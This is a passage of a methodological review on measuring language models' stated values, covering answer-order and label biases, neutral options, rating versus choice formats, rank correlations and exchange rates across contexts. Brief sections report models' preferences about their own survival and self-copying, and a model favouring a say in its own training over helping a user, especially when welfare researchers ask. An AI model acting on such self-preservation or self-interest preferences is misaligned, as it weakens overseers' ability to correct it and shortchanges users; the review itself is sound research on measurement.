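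Li and colleagues cite research on the "foreign-language effect", in which people make different moral judgments when they use a foreign language, often more utilitarian ones. This effect is not enough to conclude that a bilingual person has a separate set of values for each language. Similarly, if a model's verdict changes when the question is translated, this shows only that the language affected the answer. To show that the change reflects learned values, a researcher needs evidence that it is larger than the change between paraphrases in one language, and that it follows a pattern found in texts in that language or among its speakers.

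### Checking that two wordings are equivalent

No two wordings are exactly alike, so a model that changes its answer may have responded to a real difference. To check for such differences, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers examine 100 edited posts. Both judged that every edited post kept the central conflict of the original, and 94 per cent of the posts passed all five checks, which also covered unintended changes and whether the language sounded natural. But a reader may still reach a different verdict when the conflict is unchanged, as the man's defence of himself shows.

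When a study has thousands of items, researchers often use a language model for the checks and compare its ratings with human ones on a sample. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the model's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.62 to 0.81. The model gave the framings high scores for preserving the facts, although some arguably changed them, such as the one that turned a harmful ideology into a contested idea.

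Back-translation is a common way to check translations. One translator puts the question into the second language, another translates it back without seeing the original, and the researcher compares the two versions. This can catch a lost or altered fact but can miss a change in tone. Li and colleagues asked two bilingual speakers to check a sample of their translations. They also compared ratings of the moral content in the two languages, which correlated at 0.83 or higher, and repeated the experiment with translations from Google Translate. The language of the reasoning again had about twice the effect of the language of the dilemma, so the result did not depend on one translator.

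Experiments can also control for the wording itself. Hwang and colleagues' paraphrases show how many flips occur without a new framing. Blandfort and colleagues compared their cues with irrelevant sentences of similar grammar, to test whether the content of a cue mattered or just the presence of another sentence.

Another kind of check is to ask people both versions of a question, which shows whether they also treat the change as relevant. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) collected such answers in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. In their scenarios, the reader must decide whether to break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. The variations state the benefit of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with the reader's family. These changes go beyond paraphrase because they may give the reader reasons to answer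 differently.

Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, averaging over three question forms, both orders and ten repetitions. The variations made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, showing each person only one version of a scenario. People were 12.2 points more likely to break the rule when doing so would help their family, 10.5 points when the suffering was vivid, and 8.3 points when the text stated the benefit. The models' shifts were therefore similar in size to people's, although most models responded most strongly to the stated benefit.

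A model's agreement with people on the original wording did not predict how closely its shifts after rewording matched human shifts. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65 per cent of the original scenarios, and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on only 35 per cent. Yet OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with the human shifts, at 0.52 when the text stated the benefit and 0.61 when it described the suffering, compared with 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. These differences are uncertain with only 20 scenarios, but they are a reason to collect human answers to both wordings.

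## Questionnaires, rating scales and response formats

Many studies of models' opinions use questionnaires written for people. Researchers give the model one question or statement at a time, and it picks an answer from a fixed list, often a rating scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A list of answers has an order and labels, just as a pair of options does. Researchers must also decide how many points the scale has and whether to include a neutral one.

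### Census questions and the letter A

In an early study, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They measured the probability each model assigned to each answer letter and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

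People split almost evenly when asked their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. In base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, how evenly the answers were spread depended on the model's size and hardly at all on the question. A bias towards the letter A explained most of this pattern, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. GPT-2's answers could suggest a mostly female or a mostly male population, depending on which option came first.

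The researchers then averaged each model's probabilities over the possible answer orders. This removed the base models' apparent opinions, leaving nearly equal probabilities for all the answers to each question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were not generally closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

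Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models best matched the opinions of lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, within the categories of income, ideology and religion, these groups also had the most evenly split answers. A model that spreads its answers evenly will therefore resemble these groups most, whatever text it learned from.

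As with pairs of options, a strong lean towards one letter can make the average look even when the model has a weak preference. The census results show that any opinions were weak compared with the effect of order and labels, so a ranking based on one order is unreliable.

### Later models and the last answer

Newer models still respond to answer order, but often in the other direction. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) ran more than 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models, using World Values Survey questions. All nine favoured the last answer. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer over 20 times as often when that answer was listed last rather than first. Larger models generally answered more consistently.

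In this experiment each answer kept its number when it moved ("1=Very important" went to the end of the list), so the change came from position and not from the number. Other studies, such as *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), leave the numbers in place and reverse only the words. That design cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of the label, and neither can the usual swap of two options.

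Two recent tests of reversing the response scale gave very different results. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), the average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 differed by about 0.20 between the two directions, and the models tended to choose later answers. That test used only versions of Phi-3-mini, a small model. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the scale moved a summary measure only from 0.570 to 0.584, although the more detailed results showed position effects.

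Yes/no questions also still produce biased answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found extreme biases in current instruction-tuned and reasoning models, some towards "yes" and others towards "no".

### Reversed scales compared with real countries

A shift of 0.20 is hard to judge without knowing how much people differ. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) measured how much average answers varied between 15 countries on 180 questions with four-point scales from international opinion surveys. The standard deviation was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

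Researchers put the same questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, three times each at temperature 0. In one comparison, they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important". In another, they asked for the answer's label, such as "Rather important", instead of its number, such as "2". Neither change alters the meaning of the question.

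All five models changed their answers significantly, and the shifts often exceeded 0.114. Khan and colleagues measured a shift by weighting each format's average by its share of the answers and taking the difference. With equal numbers of answers in the two formats, this gives half the gap between the two averages, which is also the standard deviation of those averages, so the comparison with countries is fair. A shift of 0.114 therefore means the averages were 0.228 apart, about two-thirds of a step on a four-point scale.

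Changing only the answer format could therefore change which country appears to match the model most closely. Temperature 0 may exaggerate the problem, as it does for near ties between two options. But many published surveys of models use that or a similar setting, and their results would have the same weakness.

Telling the models which country to represent did not make them reliable. With one published prompt, the average distance between models' answers and countries' answers was 6.1 times the average distance between countries. Optimising the prompt automatically reduced the ratio to 1.9. Even then, on these questions, another country's answers were a better guide to a country's opinions than the answers of a model told to imitate it.

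### Rating cover letters

The same researchers looked for hidden preferences in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote technology applicants' cover letters in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The five models then evaluated 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions defined by the psychologist Geert Hofstede.

Khan and colleagues varied four features of the task. The models rated the two letters against each other or one at a time, on a scale of four, five or six points. They took the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. They either gave only a rating or explained their reasons first. The table shows the size of each effect, with an asterisk where *p* was below 0.05.

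| Cultural dimension | Joint or separate rating | Number of points | Assigned role | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long- or short-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
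| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

Asking for reasons had the largest average effect, 0.34, followed by the assigned role at 0.21. The other two averaged less than 0.1. Asking for reasons had the largest effect on three dimensions, and the role had the largest effect on the other three. Some of the larger figures are uncertain. For example, the effect of asking for reasons on uncertainty avoidance was not significant.

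The number of points on a scale is clearly a matter of format, but the other changes are harder to classify. A career coach and a hiring manager could reasonably want different things from a letter, although the researchers chose roles they thought should agree. A model that explains its rating may also take into account details it would otherwise have missed. That would be a good reason for its ratings with and without an explanation to differ, but a researcher would still have to decide which one to call its preference.

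Reasoning can strengthen a model's preference as well as change it. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, tested ten models on benchmarks of social bias, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. In one set of comparisons between a man and a woman for some advantage, Llama 3.1 70B favoured women by 24 percentage points without reasoning and by 77 points with it. In a smaller test with 54 versions of the prompt, reasoning also made preferences more consistent across versions. An answer that is consistent across prompts may therefore still be affected by the response format.

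### When GPT-4o can answer "no preference"

The claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others rests on forced choices. Khan and colleagues took the 11 countries from the original analysis and asked GPT-4o about every pair in both orders, three times, at temperature 1. One version used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and the other dropped that option, so every answer favoured one country.

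On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison, so every country scored 0.50. On the four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated exchange rates, but the researchers here only averaged ratings. The researchers' hierarchy cannot confirm or refute the published rates, because a country can have the highest average rating by a small margin.

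They conclude that the forced format produces the apparent preference. GPT-4o may value the lives equally, and a four-point scale has no option for that. But a model with no lean would choose at random or, as the indifference hypothesis proposes, repeat a fixed answer. Averaging over the two orders would then give every country about 0.50, apart from sampling error. A stable hierarchy requires something about the countries to influence the answers, which could be a faint association with a country's name that matters only when the model has to break a tie.

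The neutral answer may instead conceal a preference. Developers train assistants to avoid ranking people by nationality, and "No preference" may be a learned reply to any question that seems to ask for such a ranking. Experiments by Marcuzzi and colleagues give this some support. When they added "Prefer not to answer" to the comparisons of men and women, Llama 3.1 70B chose it 92 per cent of the time but still favoured women by 33 percentage points in the remaining answers.

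That was less than half of the original 77-point lean, however. On the stereotype test BBQ, the ten models chose the neutral answer between 81 and nearly 100 per cent of the time, and the lean in their remaining answers shrank by at least 5 points in nine of them. Marcuzzi and colleagues describe the neutral option as having only a marginal effect on leans. This description fits their sentence-based tests better than BBQ, but on some of those tests the models rarely used the neutral option, so there was little reason to expect most answers to change. The definite answers that remain are also a selected group, presumably from the questions on which the model leaned most, so they cannot show how it would have answered the others.

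Models' claims to be neutral deserve more suspicion. Marcuzzi and colleagues searched models' explanations for pairs in which the model said it was choosing at random in both orders. In those cases, Llama 3.1 70B chose the same gender both times in 90 per cent of the comparisons where an advantage was at stake, whereas random choices would have matched in about half. It also favoured women by 72 points when the prompt told it to answer randomly. The model's choices were not random, but they may not reflect a considered preference, just as people asked for a random number pick 7 too often without valuing it more than 6.

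The position of the neutral answer could also matter. In the country test, "No preference" was always in the middle, where it would stay even if the scale were reversed or the countries swapped. Rupprecht and colleagues found that adding a middle option shifted the answers of several of the larger models towards the centre of the scale. Marcuzzi and colleagues always put their neutral answer last. Varying the neutral answer's position would show how much it affects how often models choose that answer.

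A stronger test would vary the number of lives. If GPT-4o still chose "No preference" between one life in one country and a thousand in another, the answer would be a fixed reply to a sensitive topic. If it chose the larger number but answered "No preference" when the numbers were equal, that would be much better evidence that it is really indifferent between countries.

### Neutral answers change the ranking of values

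Allowing neutral answers affects whether a model's stated values appear to match its choices. *Mind the Gap* asked 24 models directly which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, matters more, and compared their answers with their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the direct questions allowed "Equal Preference" or "Depends", the models chose those answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time.

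Leaving out the neutral answers raised the rank correlation between stated values and forced choices in many models, probably because forced answers to close comparisons had added noise to the stated ranking. In Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below in many models because so few definite choices remained. The same model can therefore appear to act on its values or to ignore them, depending on where the researcher allows neutral answers.

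### Asking about one option at a time

Forced choices became popular partly because rating scales have their own weakness. Trhlik and colleagues explain that a rating is meaningful only if the model uses the scale the same way each time, whereas a comparison needs no common standard.

Asking about options separately can also miss preferences that a direct comparison reveals. Marcuzzi and colleagues asked models whether a school should hire Mary and, in a separate question, whether it should hire James. They also asked which of the two it should hire. Llama 3.1 70B showed the 77-point lean towards women when it chose who should receive an advantage, but almost none in its answers to the separate yes/no questions. Those questions measure approval, so a model that thinks both candidates are good enough will say "yes" twice, even if it would always hire Mary over James.

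*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings, choices and free text on a much larger scale. It gave 35 configurations of open-weight models the same 5,144 situations in three forms. Each model rated every response separately, chose between responses shown in both orders, and wrote its own response without seeing the others. A separate 40-item questionnaire measured the model's agreement with ten basic values, such as security and benevolence.

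Only 17 configurations gave enough usable ratings and choices to compare. In the median configuration, the higher-rated response won about 73 per cent of the choices, counting tied ratings as half a win. Ratings and choices were positively related in all 17 configurations for each of the four collections of situations, although only ten configurations met every statistical requirement. Ratings therefore help predict choices, but they are a poor substitute for asking the model to choose between two particular responses.

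The researchers also inferred a ranking of the ten values from each kind of answer. The table shows how closely the rankings agreed.

| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free text | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free text | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire and free text | 0.04 |

GLM-4.7's answers to one difficult social situation differed across three response formats. When it rated possible responses, it gave the highest rating to one that offered support and financial advice. When it compared them, a different response won all eight of its comparisons. When it answered in its own words, it wrote about legal options, safety and regaining control.

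The free-text correlations are less certain than the one between ratings and choices, because another program had to identify the values in each text. The main scoring method found no values in almost half of the texts, while a different method found some in 97 per cent. No configuration met the study's requirement for usable free-text scores in all four collections. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from the scoring programs rather than the models.

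Position affected the choices in all 18 configurations that Chetvergov and colleagues could test for it. Net leans ranged from 11 percentage points towards B to 16 towards A. The median was 2 points towards A, but this is a poor measure of the usual size of the effect because ten configurations leaned towards A and eight towards B. Opposite leans on different questions could also have cancelled out within a configuration.

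The models strongly preferred the responses they had written themselves. Their median preference score was 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a choice that changed with the order of the options counted as 0. The models may have consistently chosen familiar phrasing, so the result does not show that they recognised their own values.

### Short answers and long ones

Preferences inferred from one kind of free text can also differ from those inferred from another. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after alignment training. In the short format, a model chose between two actions in an everyday dilemma, and the researchers inferred its values from those choices. In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with the most important first. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument,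 and the researchers counted a value that tended to appear early as a strong preference.

The two formats gave weakly correlated results. Rankings from 5 arguments also agreed poorly with rankings from 10 or 20, although the rankings from 10 and 20 agreed more with each other. Alignment training only modestly improved the agreement between short and long answers.

Unreliable measurement could explain part of the disagreement between short and long answers. If the errors in two measures are independent, their expected correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For example, if each format's ranking correlates 0.6 with a repeat of itself, the expected correlation between the formats is at most 0.6, even if both measure the same preferences. When Nair and Wang sampled long answers repeatedly, the OLMo model family gave inconsistent rankings, which may be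 why its short and long answers also disagreed. Comparing the two formats is more informative for model families whose long answers were stable.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) pairs a five-point agreement scale with open answers because models, like people, may tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Open answers avoid that problem and are closer to ordinary use, but they replace the biases of the scale with those of the person or system that codes the text.

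### How many orderings a rating scale needs

Reversing a five-point scale leaves the middle score in place. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) used ten orders instead. Five were rotations of the usual sequence, such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and five were rotations of the reversed sequence, so each score appeared twice in every position.

Six models judged texts on these scales, with each score described in writing. Without a position effect, they would have chosen each position 20 per cent of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31 per cent of the time and the first 12 per cent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose the first position 28 per cent of the time and the last 17 per cent. The larger gpt-oss-120b chose each position close to 20 per cent of the time.

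Xu and colleagues then tested how many orders they needed to average before the scores stopped getting closer to human ratings. For the models that benefited, averaging three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from averaging ten, and five gave about 85 per cent. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set. Asking ten times in the same order at temperature 0 gave only 8 per cent of the improvement.

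These figures are close to what simple statistics would predict. If each random order adds an independent error, the variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/*K* for *K* orders. The share of the ten-order reduction achieved with *K* orders is

$$\frac{1 - 1/K}{1 - 1/10}$$

which is 74 per cent for three orders and 89 per cent for five. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore use about five orders and spend the rest on more questions. Close decisions may need more. Even for gpt-oss-120b, which had little overall position bias, switching from the usual order to the balanced average changed the top-rated response for 21 to 38 per cent of prompts.

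Other remedies reduced the position effect less. It was about the same at every temperature from 0 to 1, and telling the models to ignore the order left it almost unchanged. Giving them two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. In most models, the effect was weakest on scales of three or five points and stronger on scales of two or nine.

When a questionnaire asks several questions in one prompt, their order can change the scores, and shuffling the answer options does not prevent this. When Xu and colleagues asked for scores on four or six criteria together, the order of the criteria had a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests. At most, moving a criterion changed its average score by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Researchers can avoid this by asking each question separately, or they can shuffle the questions as well as the answers.

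Averaging over answer orders also compresses ratings, as it does choice probabilities. Suppose a model would rate a statement 5 but follows the position of the answers in 40 per cent of its replies. Over a balanced set of orders, those replies average 3, the midpoint of the scale, so the final rating is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2. Using more orders makes this estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to 5.

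## Comparing whole rankings across prompts

Preference studies publish rankings and utilities, so the stability of the whole set matters more than the stability of single answers. To test it, researchers fit a set of utilities with one version of the prompt, repeat this with another version, and correlate the two sets. Random errors in single answers partly cancel out because each utility depends on many comparisons. That is why 8.8 per cent of JEV's choices could flip between the two option orders while its scores from those orders correlated at 0.98.

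These studies use Pearson's and Spearman's correlations. Pearson's equals 1 when the two sets of utilities, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman's applies the same calculation to the ranks, so it equals 1 whenever both sets put the options in the same order, even if the gaps between utilities differ.

### The checks in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues varied five features of the prompt for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

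| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Language | English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian, Spanish |
| Syntax | Altered capital letters, punctuation and spacing, and typing errors |
| Question | Paraphrases such as "Which of these choices would you select?" |
| Option labels | A/B, C/D, X/Y, 1/2, One/Two, Alpha/Beta, Red/Blue |
| Preceding text | None, or logs from a software-repair benchmark |

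The reported Pearson correlations are high for every feature in both models. For the software logs, the utilities of seven outcomes also hardly changed across ten measurements taken as the prompt revealed more of a programming task. The two models' rankings are therefore not artifacts of English phrasing or of the letters A and B.

The baseline is weak, however. Mazeika and colleagues compared the real utilities with randomly generated ones, which have an expected correlation of zero. With 500 outcomes, two unrelated sets of utilities would rarely correlate above 0.1, so beating this baseline shows only that the sets are somewhat related.

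A better yardstick comes from another part of the same paper, where the researchers had a language model answer as various American politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13, so the method can detect very different values. Those for Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who are political allies, correlated at 0.98. Two prompts whose utilities correlate at 0.98 could therefore differ as much as the model's portrayals of these two allies.

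The label check is also a poor measure of the size of label effects. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both option orders, which gives every outcome each label equally often. Suppose a model has no label effect with one pair of labels and a strong one with another. In the earlier example with scores of 3, 2 and 0, a label effect of *b* = 2 shrank the fitted gaps from 1 and 2 to 0.53 and 1.15. The scores from the two label pairs would still correlate above 0.999, because averaging kept the order of the outcomes and the approximate ratio between the gaps.

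The same applies to paraphrases that change the position effect. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compared 50 prompts and found that if a prompt biases the model towards the first option when the options are names, it is likely to do so when they are cities. So a wording can have its own position effect, but averaging over the option orders removes most of it from the ranking.

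### Fifty outcomes in five writing tasks

The software logs were unrelated to the choice that followed them. Trhlik and colleagues instead varied what they call the deployment context, the larger task in which the model makes its choice. In one line at the top of the prompt, they told the model, for example, that it was writing a Reddit post. In another line after the options, they told it to reason within that task before choosing. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning.

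They tested five models on the four writing tasks (news article, Reddit post, school essay and video blog script) and the bare question. The 50 outcomes covered human lives in seven world regions, money and debts, animals, AI systems gaining power, the model's own survival, and world events such as nuclear war. The experiment collected 122,500 answers per model.

Models' rankings stayed broadly similar across contexts. The Spearman correlation between a model's rankings in any two contexts averaged 0.96. But when the researchers tested each outcome separately, 60.8 per cent changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

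| Model | Outcomes that changed rank in at least one pair of contexts | Share of all comparisons with a significant change | Median shift in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 12% | 1.69-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 17% | 2.15-fold |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 29% | 2.33-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 18% | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 33% | 3.68-fold |

In the first column, each outcome has ten chances to change, because five contexts make ten pairs. The second column, which averages 21.9 per cent, better shows what happens when a researcher switches from one context to another. Neither column measures the size of a change, which averaged 2.5 places out of 50. There were 980 answers about each outcome per context, enough to make quite small changes statistically significant.

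### Why a correlation of 0.96 allows these changes

When a list contains different kinds of outcome, a correlation over it mostly reflects the large differences between those kinds. In this invented example, the utilities come from the same model in two contexts.

| Outcome | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war breaks out | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| You receive $1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| You receive $100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
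| A death is averted in Europe | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| A death is averted in South Asia | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| A death is averted in Sub-Saharan Africa | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The order of the three regions reverses, but the Pearson correlation over all six outcomes is above 0.99. It is 0.98 excluding nuclear war and −1 for the three regions alone. Adding a few disasters to the list can therefore raise the correlation without making the model more consistent about the regions.

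For rankings, the possible size of the changes follows from Spearman's formula. If *d* is the change in each outcome's rank and *n* is the number of outcomes,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 corresponds to a root-mean-square change in rank of about four places. The list from Trhlik and colleagues included 14 outcomes about human life. If these held consecutive ranks and their order reversed while nothing else moved, the correlation would still be 0.956.

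No such complete reversal occurred, but the correlations within some groups were much lower than 0.96. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Group | Number of outcomes | Average correlation between contexts | Share of comparisons with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 9 | 0.92 | 34% |
| Human life | 14 | 0.88 | 24% |
| The model's survival | 4 | 0.94 | 22% |
| Money and debts | 11 | 0.94 | 20% |
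| AI systems | 6 | 0.96 | 19% |
| World events | 6 | 0.96 | 7% |

For human life, the correlation between the two most different contexts was 0.42 in Qwen3 30B and 0.59 in Llama 3.3 70B. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the instability is concentrated in human life and self-preservation, which matter most for safety. The evidence is good for human life but weak for self-preservation, because three of the five models kept the four survival outcomes in the same order in every context. With only four outcomes, a single swap between neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.8.

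A low rank correlation can be misleading too. In a side experiment, Trhlik and colleagues ranked nine models by the emotions and personality traits in their writing. The rankings differed considerably between contexts, but the underlying scores typically differed from those of a reference text by only 0.3 percentage points. The models' scores were so close that tiny changes reordered them. The utilities of the seven regions may also be close, so a large change in their ranking need not mean a large change in utility.

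### Exchange rates

An exchange rate uses the distances between utilities, so it can change even when a ranking does not. To compute one, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of each good, such as lives saved in a country, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

If two countries have the same slope *a*, the number of lives in country Y that are worth one life in country X is

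$$e^{(b_X - b_Y)/a}$$

The exchange rate depends exponentially on the gap between the two curves, so a small change in the gap can change the rate a lot. With a slope of 0.5, a gap of 1.15 gives a rate of 10 to 1, while a gap of 0.8 gives about 5 to 1. That change of 0.35 is small on a scale where most utilities lie between −3 and 3. If it affected only the outcomes about one country, ten of 500, the utilities with and without the change would still correlate above 0.99. High correlations over the full list therefore don't show that the published exchange rates are stable.

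For GPT-4o, those rates were far from equal. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium's rerun with a similar method, cites the original finding as roughly 20 American lives for one Nigerian life. A moderate change in the gap would alter the size of such a rate but not its direction, though it could easily reverse a rate of 1.2 to 1.

Trhlik and colleagues used a simpler measure, the ratio of one outcome's utility to another's, with the utility of "no change" set to zero in every context. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Between two contexts, the ratio typically differed by a factor of 1.55. For human lives compared with $1 million or $100 million, it varied by a factor of 1.89 across the five contexts.

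Part of this variation may come from the use of ratios. A ratio is unstable when its denominator is near zero, as the utility of receiving $1 may be. It also depends on the position of "no change", because utilities are measured from that point. Suppose outcomes A and B have utilities of 2 and 0.5, a ratio of 4. If "no change" falls by 1 relative to both, their utilities become 3 and 1.5 and the ratio falls to 2, although the difference between A and B is still 1.5. Something like this may have happened with Mistral Small 4, which strongly disfavoured "no change" in the Reddit context. For 5 per cent of its pairs, the ratio changed by a factor of more than 155.

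Sampling error also adds to the shift, since the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. A fair baseline would be the same statistic for five repeated runs in one context. In a repeat of the experiment on Qwen3 30B without reasoning, the median shift fell from 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold, so sampling error cannot have exceeded 1.36-fold in that version. Answering without reasoning is also closer to the single-letter answers in *Utility Engineering*, so those exchange rates may be less sensitive to context than the 2.47-fold shift suggests. But the ratio between money and lives still shifted 1.79-fold.

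Some changes do not depend on ratios. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from modifying and copying itself above averting one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog script, and for none in the other three contexts.

### Context, paraphrase and temperature

Trhlik and colleagues also gave all five models the comparisons of 15 countries mentioned earlier. Four of the six traits were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and the other two, democracy and life expectancy, were factual. For Llama 3.3 70B, they measured the effects of context, paraphrase and temperature with the same statistical test for a change in the choices over all 105 pairs of countries.

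| What changed | Tests with a significant difference | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

At a 5 per cent threshold, one test in twenty would be significant by chance, so the result for temperature is about what we would expect if temperature had no effect. The three significant results for paraphrase are not clearly above chance either. In a second, more sensitive test, on the rank of each country, 8.9 per cent of comparisons between wordings and 35.6 per cent of comparisons between contexts showed a significant change. Paraphrasing therefore had an effect, but a much smaller one than context.

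The first test probably understates the effect of context. It adds up the changes over all pairs of countries, so a change towards the first country in one pair can cancel a change towards the second country in another. It also leaves out answers that changed with the order of the options, about a fifth of the total.

The paraphrases were mild. One changed the opening line to "You are composing a reddit post". Each context also had only one alternative wording. Larger rewordings can have larger effects. In the investment experiments, new sentences changed the models' apparent attitude to risk.

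The number of significant results is also a poor measure of how much the rankings moved. When Llama 3.3 70B answered without reasoning, the number of significant differences between contexts rose from 22 to 41 out of 60. But on the subjective traits, the gap in average rank between richer and poorer countries varied less across contexts, by 1.3 places instead of 2.0. Smaller differences were easier to detect because the answers were less noisy.

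That gap was the main finding of an earlier audit by Kerche, Zook and Graham, who concluded that GPT-4o-mini systematically favours the Global North. In the newer data, all five models favoured the North more than their own average with the bare question, and less than their average in the video blog script. Llama 3.3 70B ranked northern countries 2.7 places higher than southern ones on subjective traits with the bare question, but only 0.7 places higher in the script. An audit that uses only the bare question would therefore overstate how strongly these models favour the North in other settings.

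### Who asks, and how

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group of partners in April, reports similar tests of the model's preferences among 3,600 tasks. The model was shown two tasks at a time and completed the one it preferred. Anthropic used these choices to rate the tasks with Elo, a scoring system from chess that closely resembles the Bradley–Terry model.

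The researchers then changed the question. One version was a casual paraphrase, and another told the model that other agents would complete the tasks it didn't choose. Three others asked which task seemed most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful. The ratings from all versions except the one about helpfulness correlated at between 0.73 and 0.89. The ranking by helpfulness correlated at only 0.48 with the ranking by preference. Anthropic concludes that the model's preferences are relatively robust to rewording and differ from its judgments of which tasks are most helpful.

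The second conclusion is sound, because "most helpful" is a different question. The first is harder to judge without knowing how closely two runs with the same wording would agree. Each task took part in about 50 comparisons, so the standard error of its score is at least 0.28 in log-odds. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, two runs with the same wording would correlate at about 0.76, and a correlation of 0.73 could occur with almost no effect of wording. If the standard deviation were 1, such runs would correlate at about 0.93, and a correlation of 0.73 would show a considerable effect of wording.

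The list also included harmful tasks, which the model ranked at the bottom. These tasks presumably raise the correlations, as nuclear war did in the example above. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that tested the model for Anthropic, found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it chose to perform.

In another test, Anthropic asked whether the model would prefer a change to its own treatment, such as having a say in its training, or a situation in which it saved a user a few hours. It chose the change 59 per cent of the time when the question was neutral. When the prompt began "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team", the figure was 83 per cent according to one passage of the card and 91 per cent according to another. The card also gives these figures for two other models, and both chose the change most often when the prompt added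 a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. This suggests that 83 per cent is the rate with the welfare team opening and 91 per cent is the rate with the note added.

The model was much more consistent within a version. Over 30 repetitions with varied wordings and option orders, it departed from its majority answer only 8 per cent of the time. A consistency check that varied only wording and order would have missed the effect of who was asking. The three models ranked in the same order in every version, so their ranking was more stable than any single percentage.

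### Artifact or sensible response to the task?

A school essay and a news article should give the same answer about which of two deaths it would be better to prevent, so a difference between them is an artifact. In a video blog script, the model may instead be guessing its user's opinion. The welfare team's introduction is also ambiguous. The model may infer from it which answer the team hopes for, or that the answer could have real consequences. The second inference would be a better reason for the model to reconsider its answer.

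All five models moved in the same direction between the bare question and the video blog script, so the shift is probably not due to chance. It fits the idea that models learn which opinions are usual in each kind of text. So does one result from the Reddit context, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 became relatively more favourable to a crash in US house prices, which many people who can't afford a house might welcome. But in the same context it also ranked owing money higher, and typical Reddit users seem unlikely to want that.

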